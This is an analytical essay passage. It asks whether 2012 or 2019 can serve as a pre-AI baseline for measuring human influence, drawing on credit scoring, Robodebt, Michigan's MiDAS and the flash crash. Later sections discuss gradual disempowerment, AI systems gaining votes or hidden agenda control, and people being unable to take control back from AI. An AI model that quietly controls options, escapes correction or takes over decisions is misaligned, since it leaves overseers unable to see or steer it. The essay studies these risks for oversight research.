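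This changed when the company began scoring people from their files at the credit bureaus, which collect payment records from many lenders. According to *Your Credit Score Guide*, the first general-purpose FICO score appeared at the bureau Equifax in 1989, and the score reached all three major American bureaus in 1991. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages from the original lenders, urged those lenders to use credit scores. Both also introduced software that assessed mortgage applications. A local bank that wanted to sell its loans now had a strong reason to follow the formula, whatever its loan officer thought of the borrower. Kaufman, on the company's own consumer website, says 90 per cent of top lenders use FICO scores.

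An applicant with a low general credit score has less to gain from trying a second bank, because it will probably see much the same score. When loan officers used their own judgement, their prejudices differed, so applicants had several chances. But black Americans often had no second chance, because every local banker distrusted them for the same reason.

### Prejudice and access

*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell et al., 1996) examined how people decided mortgage applications just before scoring spread through the business. Lenders in the city refused 28 per cent of black and Hispanic applicants, but would have refused an estimated 20 per cent of white applicants with the same finances and property. Critics have disputed some of the data. If the estimate is about right, scoring later took away some discretion that loan officers had used to discriminate.

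Harcourt, a law professor and the best-known critic of scoring in criminal justice, argues in *Against Prediction* (2006) that prediction can distort the records it depends on. Suppose that 10 per cent of people in the north of a town carry drugs, and 5 per cent in the south. Police search 200 people in the north and 100 in the south, and find 20 and 5 carriers. The north now seems to have four times as many offenders, when it has twice as many. If police divide next year's 300 searches in proportion to those arrests, they search 240 people in the north and 60 in the south. They find 24 and 3 carriers, so the north seems to have eight times as many. Harcourt calls this a ratchet. People in the north collect more criminal records than their conduct explains, and those records then count against them in parole and sentencing.

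He objects further that watching one group closely may raise total crime if people outside it respond by offending more. He also argues that prediction changes what people think is fair, so that prison terms come to depend on what someone may do as well as on what they did. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2015), he grants that risk scores can give officials political cover for releasing prisoners, but thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs this benefit.

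The ratchet is a stronger objection to scoring in criminal justice than in credit. Arrests depend on where the police look, whereas a lender learns about every missed payment on its own loans. But lenders don't find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid, so a mistake about a whole group can last for years.

The main evidence in favour of scoring comes from lending. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) drew on public comments, earlier studies and the Fed economists' own scoring model. According to KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007), it concluded that scores predicted repayment well and were not biased against any demographic group, although black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic whites. Calvin Bradford pointed out flaws in the study in a commentary on the resulting journal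 article, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*. Even if scores are unbiased in this sense, they can pass on the effects of older disadvantages. In car insurance, for example, the Federal Trade Commission found that scores probably led black and Hispanic drivers to pay relatively more, according to beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*.

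Other researchers compared scoring with lenders' earlier methods. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, found that automated systems predicted default better than human underwriters and approved more borrowers, especially from underserved groups. All three worked for Freddie Mac, which sold such a system. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, studied a car-finance company that adopted scoring. Its profits rose by about a thousand dollars per loan, partly because it screened out risky borrowers and partly because it offered more generous loans to safer ones. Scoring probably widened access to credit overall, but some people who could have borrowed before no longer could.

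The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What Lenders See* claims that credit in America "exploded" once firms applied Fair and Isaac's methods. Lending also grew for other reasons in those years, including looser rules on interest rates and the sale of loans to investors, so the growth alone is weak evidence of scoring's effect.

A scorecard is also easier to regulate than thousands of loan officers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress extended in 1976, bars lenders from considering race, sex or religion and entitles refused applicants to the reasons. A regulator can check a scorecard for a forbidden trait, but would struggle to prove that a loan officer had considered one. In that respect, scoring may have strengthened collective control over lending while weakening individual control. The public cannot make the same check, because the FICO formula is a trade secret.

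### Reference years after about 1995

By the mid-1990s, American lenders had a general score for most borrowers, and federal judges used a sentencing table. An index of human influence that starts in 2012 would include both practices in its baseline. If the index tracks the share of loan decisions made by AI, it will show AI taking over lending when lenders adopt scores built by machine learning. In many cases, though, the new software replaces an older formula rather than a loan officer, and applicants had already lost most of their chance to persuade somebody.

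A different index might track how many loans people decide by their own judgement. It would show only a small fall after 2012, because people already decided few loans that way, and someone might wrongly conclude that automation has taken little control from people in lending. Nobody seems to have counted such decisions in 1960, so the size of the earlier fall is uncertain. The dates also differ between countries, so the American ones will be wrong for many places.

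In the federal courts, even whether judges had gained or lost discretion over sentences by 2012 depends on the starting year. They had much less in 1995 than in 1985, and regained a good deal of it in 2005. In 2012 they had more than in 1995 but less than in 1985.

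## What did rule-based computer systems decide before machine learning?

Much of a government's work is checking whether a person meets the conditions in a law, and from the 1960s officials handed more and more of this work to computers. Programmers wrote the conditions into software as fixed instructions, such as awarding a grant of a certain size to students whose parents earn below a certain amount. This differs from credit scoring, which estimates what a person will probably do. By 2012 rule-based software was awarding grants, issuing fines and carrying out much of the trade in American shares.

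### Student grants and speeding fines

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes three stages in this change. In a street-level bureaucracy, the kind Lipsky studied, an official decides each case and uses a computer, if at all, to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types the facts into a form on a screen and the software works out the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff design and maintain it, answer questions from the public, and deal with objections.

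Dutch student grants went through all three stages. At first, officials judged for themselves whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough. Some phoned students to ask how they were getting on. But officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide he could pay for his own education.

The grants office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Standard letters required standard types of decision, which required standard facts about each student, so automating each step pushed managers to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and nobody looked at a case unless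 the student objected. From about 1996 students began to enter their own details, and the clerks started to disappear too.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a driver could let him off with a warning. If the driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider why he had been in a hurry. In 1990 ordinary traffic offences moved from criminal to administrative law. Cameras now photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine. Drivers had been able to get a fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this. They could still appeal to the prosecutor, though few did, and at first the agency's letters gave no phone number.

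Both examples come from one country and involve large offices that apply laws with an if-then structure to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. In the offices they studied, software designers took over the officials' discretion, because somebody still had to decide what a vague word in the law meant. The designers of the student grant system, for example, chose a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. The Dutch could have steered this change collectively, but mostly didn't. Ministers and members of parliament approved the new laws and the spending on computers without an open debate on whether officials should stop deciding cases.

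### Programmers and the law

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it binds anyone, but the public, elected officials and courts have no way to review a change that a programmer makes. One of her examples is Colorado's benefits system, where programmers translated at least 900 rules wrongly between 2004 and 2007. One error denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that did not exist in law.

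Some of these changes are mistakes, but many come from gaps in the law. According to a summary of her argument by the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, legislators and agencies often leave open how to apply a law, so the programmer has to decide. The summary also reports her view that software meant to support decisions soon makes them, as happened to the Dutch officials with their button.

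A right to a hearing helps less than it should in these cases. Citron finds that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right, and that the notices people receive don't explain enough for them to dispute the decision. American courts also decide how much procedure a person deserves by weighing its cost against its benefit, under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A $50,000 expert examination of the code looks like a waste if one claimant has lost $2,000, but it would recover $20 million if the same error has cost 10,000 people $2,000 each. The test works badly here because the cost falls on the first case while the benefit is spread over all the others.

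### Robodebt

The best-documented failure of rule-based automation is an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. Murphy (2021) described how the scheme worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment approving a settlement between the government and the victims.

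The scheme relied on income averaging. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because the law based each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office had only the total each person's employers had paid over a longer period. The software divided that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then lost her job and lived on benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. The software divides $26,000 by the 26 fortnights of the tax year and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each. To keep the sums simple, the benefit in this example is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. On the averaged income she was entitled to only $150. The software therefore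 calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job, or $5,850 in total, although she received exactly what the law allowed.

Her case would not have been unusual. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who reported to the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

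The software then sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figures by a certain date. Anyone who did not reply, or could not produce enough evidence, received a demand for the money. The evidence was mostly payslips and bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. People thus had to disprove debts that the government had no good reason to believe they owed. The government took repayments out of later benefits and tax refunds, and used private debt collectors to pursue some people.

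According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's overview, reports that officials had earlier reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. At that pace, officials could not have made so many wrong demands in four and a half years.

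People appealed and often won. By the end of May 2017 a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases, but the government did not change the scheme or take the question to court. Each successful appeal corrected one person's debt, and the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else. In November 2019 the government agreed, in a test case, that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

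The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by a former judge, then established how the scheme had begun. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes its findings at length. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the law, and in February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left averaging out and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet approved a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Elected ministers had therefore lost control of the policy before any software ran, because the officials who wrote the proposal had misdescribed it.

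Instead of saving money, the scheme cost the government about $565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). In November 2020 the government agreed to pay $112 million on top of refunds. When Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, which covered a claim that senior officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. That claim never went to trial. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death that a false debt had contributed to.

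Officials had considered using AI. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, they consulted Data61, a government research body, which warned that the data might not be good enough. They used fixed rules instead, and the Royal Commission called the result "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Software that learned from data might have detected that tribunals kept overturning its debts if it had been given their decisions, but the tribunals had already told the government this in writing.

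### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to run its unemployment insurance. The software compared what claimants and their employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could find a discrepancy that did not exist by spreading a worker's pay evenly over a period, in this case the weeks of a quarter.

MiDAS went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could collect both from wages and tax refunds.

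The state later reviewed the 62,784 fraud findings it had made before it stopped the automatic process in August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. Staff had some part in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. Human checks seem to have helped, though not nearly enough. The 44 per cent figure is a poor guide to how staff would have done without the software, because they were mostly looking at cases it had already flagged.

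Claimants then spent years establishing that they could sue. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### Trading in shares

In financial markets, programs were taking over decisions from professionals. High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second. The consultancy TABB Group estimated that these firms accounted for about a fifth of American share trading in 2005 and about three-fifths in 2009. Such estimates are rough, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share market, noted in early 2010 that estimates were typically half of trading or more. Large investors also used programs to split big orders into small ones.

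On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint account that September, the SEC and the futures regulator traced the fall to a fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against falling prices. Its program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size, in which traders made some of the decisions and their programs took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

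High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and began selling them to one another. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. In one fourteen-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Software at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms' programs had shut off automatically until somebody could check what was happening, which left very few buyers for some shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled all of these trades.

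The futures exchange disputed how much one seller could have contributed to the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to it by placing large orders that he planned to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. On all of these accounts, nobody chose the crash. The fund's program ignored the price, unlike Hayek's tin users, who adjust to it. Even so, regulators regained some control over the market within weeks, when the exchanges began to halt trading in any large company's shares after a sudden price move.

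### The case for automation

Most automated decisions lead to no inquiry because nothing goes wrong. A student who meets the conditions receives the grant quickly, without having to impress anyone, and the girl who could sew would get the same grant as the boy. Bovens and Zouridis think Weber would have welcomed the Dutch systems because they leave hardly any room for an official's whims. They cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions met legal standards much more often when software fully supported the officials. Most errors came where the software covered only part of the case, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest.

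*Digital discretion*, a research review, concludes that software can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services but weaken professional and relational ones. As with credit scores, people whom officials used to treat badly gain from equal treatment, while a student with unusual circumstances loses the chance to explain them.

A software fault repeats in every case, which made Robodebt so harmful, but one correction can also fix them all. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, blamed Robodebt on human decisions that automation had only magnified. He was partly right, since people chose income averaging and ignored the tribunals. But officials could not have sent demands to 433,000 people without the software, so it was more than a neutral tool.

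Much depends on whether people can find out the software's rules and have a person review their case. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis proposed publishing agencies' decision trees online, adding clauses that allow exceptions for hardship, and having outsiders supervise the software. In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended similar measures, including published rules and algorithms, a clear way to request a review, and a body to audit automated decisions. Between those dates, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud in the childcare benefits affair.

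### Whether these systems count as AI

People wrote the rules for the software behind the Dutch grants, Robodebt and the MiDAS fraud findings, and only people changed them. The software did not learn from data. The program that sold the futures in 2010 also followed a fixed rule, although some other trading firms were already fitting their programs to past prices. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions, including those made by traditional rule-based systems, existed before AI.

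If AI means machine learning, these losses of individual control are therefore part of the pre-AI level. The Dutch speeding fines were already part of that level in 2012. Robodebt and MiDAS started later, so an index beginning in 2012 would show Australian and Michigan claimants losing control for reasons unrelated to AI. An index beginning in 2019 would treat Robodebt's last year as normal, then record a gain for claimants only because the government abandoned the scheme.

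If AI were defined more widely to include rule-based automation, these losses would count as caused by AI. But AI would then have been deciding Dutch student grants by 1986, so 2012, 2019 and 2022 would all be too late to serve as the pre-AI reference year.

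## Is a loss to an institution the same kind of loss as one to AI?

Being refused a loan may be much the same whether the decision comes from a bank manager, a points table or an AI system. If losing control to AI is the same kind of loss as losing it to a bureaucracy or a company, the decline in human influence began long before AI, and no year just before AI is special as a reference point. If the two losses differ, such a year can be meaningful, because it was the last time people had a kind of influence that AI takes away.

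### What institutions need from people

When Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper online in January 2025, one reader agreed with it but wrote that people had long been losing power to bureaucracies and companies, and that the paper did not explain why AI would do more than continue the trend. The first reply was that bureaucracies and companies have to keep at least some people happy and healthy enough to run them, which gives those people some bargaining power that AI would remove. One of the co-authors added that an organisation run by people can do only what people think of and agree to carry out, and gave Lipsky's front-line officials as the example.

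The need for people's agreement has sometimes changed history. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an officer at a border crossing in East Berlin, faced a growing crowd and could not get clear orders. He opened the barrier, and thousands of people walked into West Berlin. East Germany could keep its border shut only as long as officers like him were willing to do it. If the gates and guns had been automatic, his doubts would not have mattered.

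However, most people obey most of the time. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse men who felt unable to take part in a mass shooting of Jewish civilians. The historian Christopher Browning found in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at first. An institution that needs people can therefore do almost anything if enough of them comply.

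Refusing also achieves less once software does most of the staff's work. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, who checked debts for the Australian benefits agency, told the head of her department that Robodebt was claiming money people did not owe. The scheme continued for more than two years after that. The department could ignore her because the software, which did not use machine learning, needed so little from staff like her.

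This answer did not persuade the reader either. The reader thought institutions had never been well aligned with human interests, and that people had benefited from them anyway. If an economy pursues total output and ignores how wealth is divided, most people may gain at first, but the longer this goes on, the more growth differs from what a democracy would choose. The reader concluded that AI would continue the same process until institutions replaced the last people who made decisions. That final step would be the familiar problem of AI systems that don't do what people want.

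The reader is right that institutions often serve people badly, but people can still be protected when institutions need them. British coal miners went on strike in January 1972, and within seven weeks the government had conceded most of their pay claim. Ministers did not have to sympathise with the miners to concede, because most of the country's power stations burned coal. The reader's account also allows for a difference between institutions and AI, since it treats removing the last human decision-makers as a separate step.

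### States and companies as artificial agents

The British political theorist David Runciman takes the continuity argument much further back. In *The Handover* (2023) he describes states and companies as artificial agents that people built to make decisions and that now outlive and overpower their members. A state can owe money that it borrowed long before any of its citizens were born. Runciman calls the rise of these agents the first singularity, a term that writers on AI use for the point at which machines transform life beyond recognition. On this view, people began handing over control centuries ago, and both 2012 and 2022 are late in that process.

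The comparison goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man". The joints of Hobbes's artificial man were human magistrates and other officials, and if they stopped work, so did the state. If an AI system did the magistrates' work, the state would still be an artificial agent of Runciman's kind, but it would no longer depend on the magistrates. Runciman's history therefore supports continuity in who makes decisions more than continuity in what those decision-makers depend on.

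In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues compare these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and reject the picture of the models as intelligent agents. All of these technologies let people use what others have learned by condensing it, which loses detail. A price reduces what thousands of buyers and sellers know about tin to one number, and a bureaucracy's categories reduce a complicated household to an entry on a form. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing.

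If this is right, people should expect from AI roughly what they got from markets and bureaucracies, including large shifts of power and long struggles over new rules. The comparison is useful for explaining how the models work, but less useful for explaining what happens when an employer uses one. A manufacturer can learn from the price of tin, but he still has to decide what to do about it. A company can use a language model to make that decision and place the order, which a price can't do.

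Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything because factories had to reorganise around it. They doubt that more capable AI must escape human control, since people can use audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems, much as earlier workers came to tend machines. Institutions would then still need people, though for different tasks.

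The answer depends on whether organisations can keep human supervisors and still compete. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant predicted that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for people to decide will not survive. That is plausible for share trading, where programs already act faster than anyone can follow, but less so where the law slows all competitors equally. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a human being, so no Delaware company can gain an advantage by appointing a machine. But such a law only guarantees that a person signs the decision, and a director who always accepts the machine's advice has little influence over it.

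### Power passing to fewer people

Other critics think that most people could lose their influence to AI without humanity as a whole losing any. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes from a couple of days' reading, argues that the most convincing versions of the danger end with either AI systems pursuing goals that people don't want or a small number of people holding most of the power.

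A fall in labour's share of income would show that institutions rely less on people, but it would not show that AI had taken anything for itself. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital receive 40. AI then takes over all the work and income rises to 300. Wages fall to zero, and because the AI systems own nothing, the owners of capital receive all 300. Labour's share has fallen from 60 per cent to zero, but people still receive all of the country's income.

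The notes apply the same reasoning to culture and the state. AI might produce most films and songs, but people with money would still choose which ones to pay for. A government might neglect its citizens if it no longer needed their taxes, but its leaders would keep their power. According to the notes, it is hard to see how a few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were honest and did what they asked. Those people could ask the AI where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

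One of the co-authors partly answered this in the online discussion. Even chief executives and prime ministers, he wrote, often serve the institutions they appear to run, in exchange for money and status. AI would mostly serve those institutions too, because companies and governments, rather than individuals, build and deploy it. Hayek's manager, who has to cut costs constantly or lose the firm's profit, is a good example of such a leader. But a manager who can't raise costs is still far more powerful than his staff, and the notes are probably right that he would be among the last people to lose influence.

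The notes describe one way everybody might lose influence. About twenty companies develop leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for sale. People who accept less trustworthy systems get ahead of people who don't, and then adopt beliefs that justify the choice, such as the belief that an AI's own projects matter as much as theirs. Those who object use AI less, so they have less money and influence each year. According to the notes, this argument is more convincing than expected, but the loss of all human influence, with AI that does what people want, is still about ten times less likely than either of the other outcomes, though that figure is a guess.

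A few companies could also become powerful enough to resist governments. RAND ran 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026 in which former officials, business leaders and researchers responded to an imaginary AI crisis. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players repeatedly worried that a few companies might resist oversight and capture the political process. The games show what well-informed people fear when given a crisis to solve, so they are weak evidence of what will happen.

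If the main danger is that power passes to fewer people, AI would continue the concentration that Gardiner Means measured in 1929, when a few hundred boards controlled nearly half of American corporate wealth. In that case, 1929 might be a more useful reference year than 2019.

### RAND's model of losing control

Most of this argument uses words such as "power" and "control" without a unit of measurement. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to supply one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They write that no widely accepted measures exist for tracking how AI erodes people's ability to decide things together. Their model of collective steering uses social choice theory, the study of collective decision processes and procedures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), including how a group should turn its members' votes or preferences into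 one decision.

Its main concept here is the decisive coalition, a group of members who get what they want whatever the others think. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power as soon as any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They then describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

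- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power themselves.
- AI agenda control: AI systems affect which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose five town councillors award one grant a year by majority vote. Any three of them can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Larger coalitions can also decide, but they aren't minimal because they could lose a member and still win. The residents have proposed a clinic, a library and a playground. Three councillors want the clinic, so they outvote the other two and the town gets it.

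Now suppose software removes every project that costs more than $1 million before the councillors see the list. The clinic costs $1.2 million, so they choose between the library and the playground. Any three of them can still decide between those two, but even all five could not choose the clinic.

Next, the town drops the cost limit and gives two of the five seats to AI systems. Three votes still win, so there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one now consists entirely of people. Six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both AI systems. The three people can still choose the clinic if they agree. If they disagree, the AI systems' votes decide the outcome. If both AI seats use the same model and always vote together, they need only one person's vote to win.

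| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | People in each, on average | People needed to choose the clinic without AI votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people, with the cost limit | 10 | 3 | 3 | Impossible |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Three people and no AI | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows what happens if the town abolishes the two seats. Abolishing them counts as human disenfranchisement if the town did so because AI took over part of the work. But the figures would be the same if the town had only wanted to save money, so the measures show a loss but not its cause. They would also show a loss for Means's boards, where a few directors had replaced thousands of shareholders.

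The end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, and none of its members has to be an AI system. If councillors let their chairman decide everything, he alone is that coalition and the committee has reached the end state. An absolute monarchy would have reached it centuries ago. In an interview that RAND published in June 2026, Boudreaux describes a narrower end state in which AI systems are in control. Researchers who apply the mathematical definition to past centuries would find many societies already at or near the end state, in several cases long before their citizens could vote.

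An AI seat does not always mean a loss either. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a legislature of millions of AI systems, each trained on one person's needs and beliefs, that debate and vote for that person. Each system could ask its owner to vote directly on the issues the owner cares about most. Measures that count only the legislature's members would show people as having no power in it. Yet if the systems followed their owners' wishes, a citizen might have more say than by voting once every few years. Likewise, the town's two AI seats need not be a loss if each one votes as an absent councillor has instructed.

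### The fixed rule

Moon and Boudreaux would not count the cost limit as a loss to AI, because their third pathway requires an AI system to affect the options and the limit is one line of ordinary software. Their measures do not detect the loss if the researcher considers only the projects on the councillors' list. If she includes the projects that never reached it, the measures show a loss, since nobody can choose the clinic. But they would show the same loss if an AI system had removed the clinic, or if the town clerk had deliberately discarded the application.

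People controlled agendas long before AI. Howard Smith, who chaired the committee that decides which bills reach a vote in the US House of Representatives, held up civil rights bills in the 1950s by not calling meetings. If historians applied the model to Congress without restricting it to AI, they would probably find a great deal of agenda control in the possible reference years.

The losses differ if the councillors can learn about the limit and change it. If they set it themselves last year, three of them can repeal it, add the clinic to the list and vote for the clinic, so the limit only adds an extra vote. If a programmer wrote the limit and told nobody, the councillors have lost something important without knowing it. Boudreaux thinks that AI agenda control would be practically invisible in this way, because people would not know about the options it excluded. But Robodebt's software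 followed a fixed rule, and its victims still had trouble finding out how it had calculated their debts.

AI makes the problem harder in one respect. Anyone who gets hold of the cost limit can understand it in seconds. A machine-learning system might instead rank projects by patterns in thousands of earlier grants and drop the clinic from the list without anyone, including the system's developers, being able to say exactly why. The councillors could still demand to see the full list of applications. For this sort of loss, whether people can read the rule may matter more than whether the software uses AI.

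### Where the difference lies

For individual control, losses to institutions and to AI look much the same. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* argues that when a person no longer decides, people lose both discretion and an encounter in which somebody acknowledges them as worth deciding about. That is a real loss, but many borrowers had already lost the encounter to credit scores in the 1990s. AI might even return part of what the scorecard took away. The scorecard gave Ben, the invented borrower who missed a payment because he was in hospital, no way to explain. A bank could now have a language model read his letter and take his illness into account, although Ben might reasonably doubt whether that amounted to acknowledgement.

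The distribution of influence was changing long before AI. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the announcement by Kulveit and colleagues, pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. His main example was the aristocracy's decline because of the industrial revolution, and he suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing too. But the aristocrats' power went to other people, first manufacturers and later voters. If AI makes a few owners rich, that is the same kind of change, though it concentrates power instead of spreading it. If AI systems themselves gain the power, no measure of how evenly people share influence will capture the loss, because people could all have equal influence and still have almost none.

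The two kinds of loss are more alike for collective steering. Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to take control back from AI because the AI systems would have to agree, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. Weber thought an established bureaucracy was hard to destroy for similar reasons. But officials retire and die, and voters can elect a government that dismisses them. Officials also have children at school and parents in hospital, so they have to live with the institutions they run. AI systems have no such reason to want those institutions to serve people well, unless their developers manage to give them one.

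AI could also help people make decisions together. Some democratic theorists favour mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the hope that AI could enlarge such groups and guide divided citizens towards agreement. It calls the idea behind them attractive but implausible. Even if it worked, any agreement would depend on how the AI mediator put the question, which is another case of agenda control.

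The clearest difference is in reliance on people, which grew under earlier institutions but may shrink with AI. Weber's bureaucracies and Polanyi's factories took away individual control, but they needed millions of clerks and workers, and the workers could strike. Governments came to depend on taxing the wages of these clerks and workers. Players in RAND's games warned that if output grew without employment, income-tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose. No earlier institution combined greater power over people with less need for them on a comparable scale, except perhaps states funded by oil.

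For this sense of influence, a pre-AI reference year can be meaningful, but it doesn't mark a clean break, because fixed software had already reduced the need for people in jobs that consisted of applying rules. The Dutch grants office needed fewer clerks by the late 1990s, and Robodebt needed hardly anyone to send out its demands. Schools, hospitals and most offices still depended on human judgement. If AI replaces that judgement too, the relevant year is the one before it began to do so, which may differ between a call centre and a court.

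## Can 2012 or 2019 serve as the last year before AI?

Neither 2012 nor 2019 can serve as the pre-AI reference year if that means the last year before AI began to replace human judgement. The argument for 2012 is that image recognition had a breakthrough that autumn, and the argument for 2019 is that it came before both the pandemic and the chatbots. But by 2012 software that learned from data was already blocking credit cards and choosing advertisements, and by 2019 it was helping the Dutch government pick out families for investigation.

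### Image recognition and the case for 2012

From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to write programs that could sort photographs from a collection called ImageNet into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. In 2012 a neural network now called AlexNet got all five guesses wrong for 15.3 per cent of photographs, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs set the network's 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Rival teams had mostly chosen by hand which features their software should look for.

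Google bought the three researchers' company in March 2013, and within two years nearly every team in the contest used a similar network. Autumn 2012 is therefore a good date for when researchers changed their methods, often called the start of the deep-learning era. It is a worse date for a change in anyone's influence, because companies took years to put the new networks into products. Google Translate, for example, began using them in late 2016. An index that only had to begin before deep learning affected ordinary people could start in 2014 almost as well as in 2012.

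### Machine learning that was already in use

Older kinds of machine learning were making decisions about the public twenty years before AlexNet. In 1992 an American company, HNC Software, launched Falcon, a neural network that scores card payments for fraud risk. The bank sets a threshold and can refuse or query any payment that scores above it. In 1994 Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly reported that a similar network, tested at Mellon Bank, had found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's fixed rules, with a twentieth of the false alarms. Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company, bought HNC in 2002, and by the early 2010s it said Falcon monitored well over a billion card accounts.

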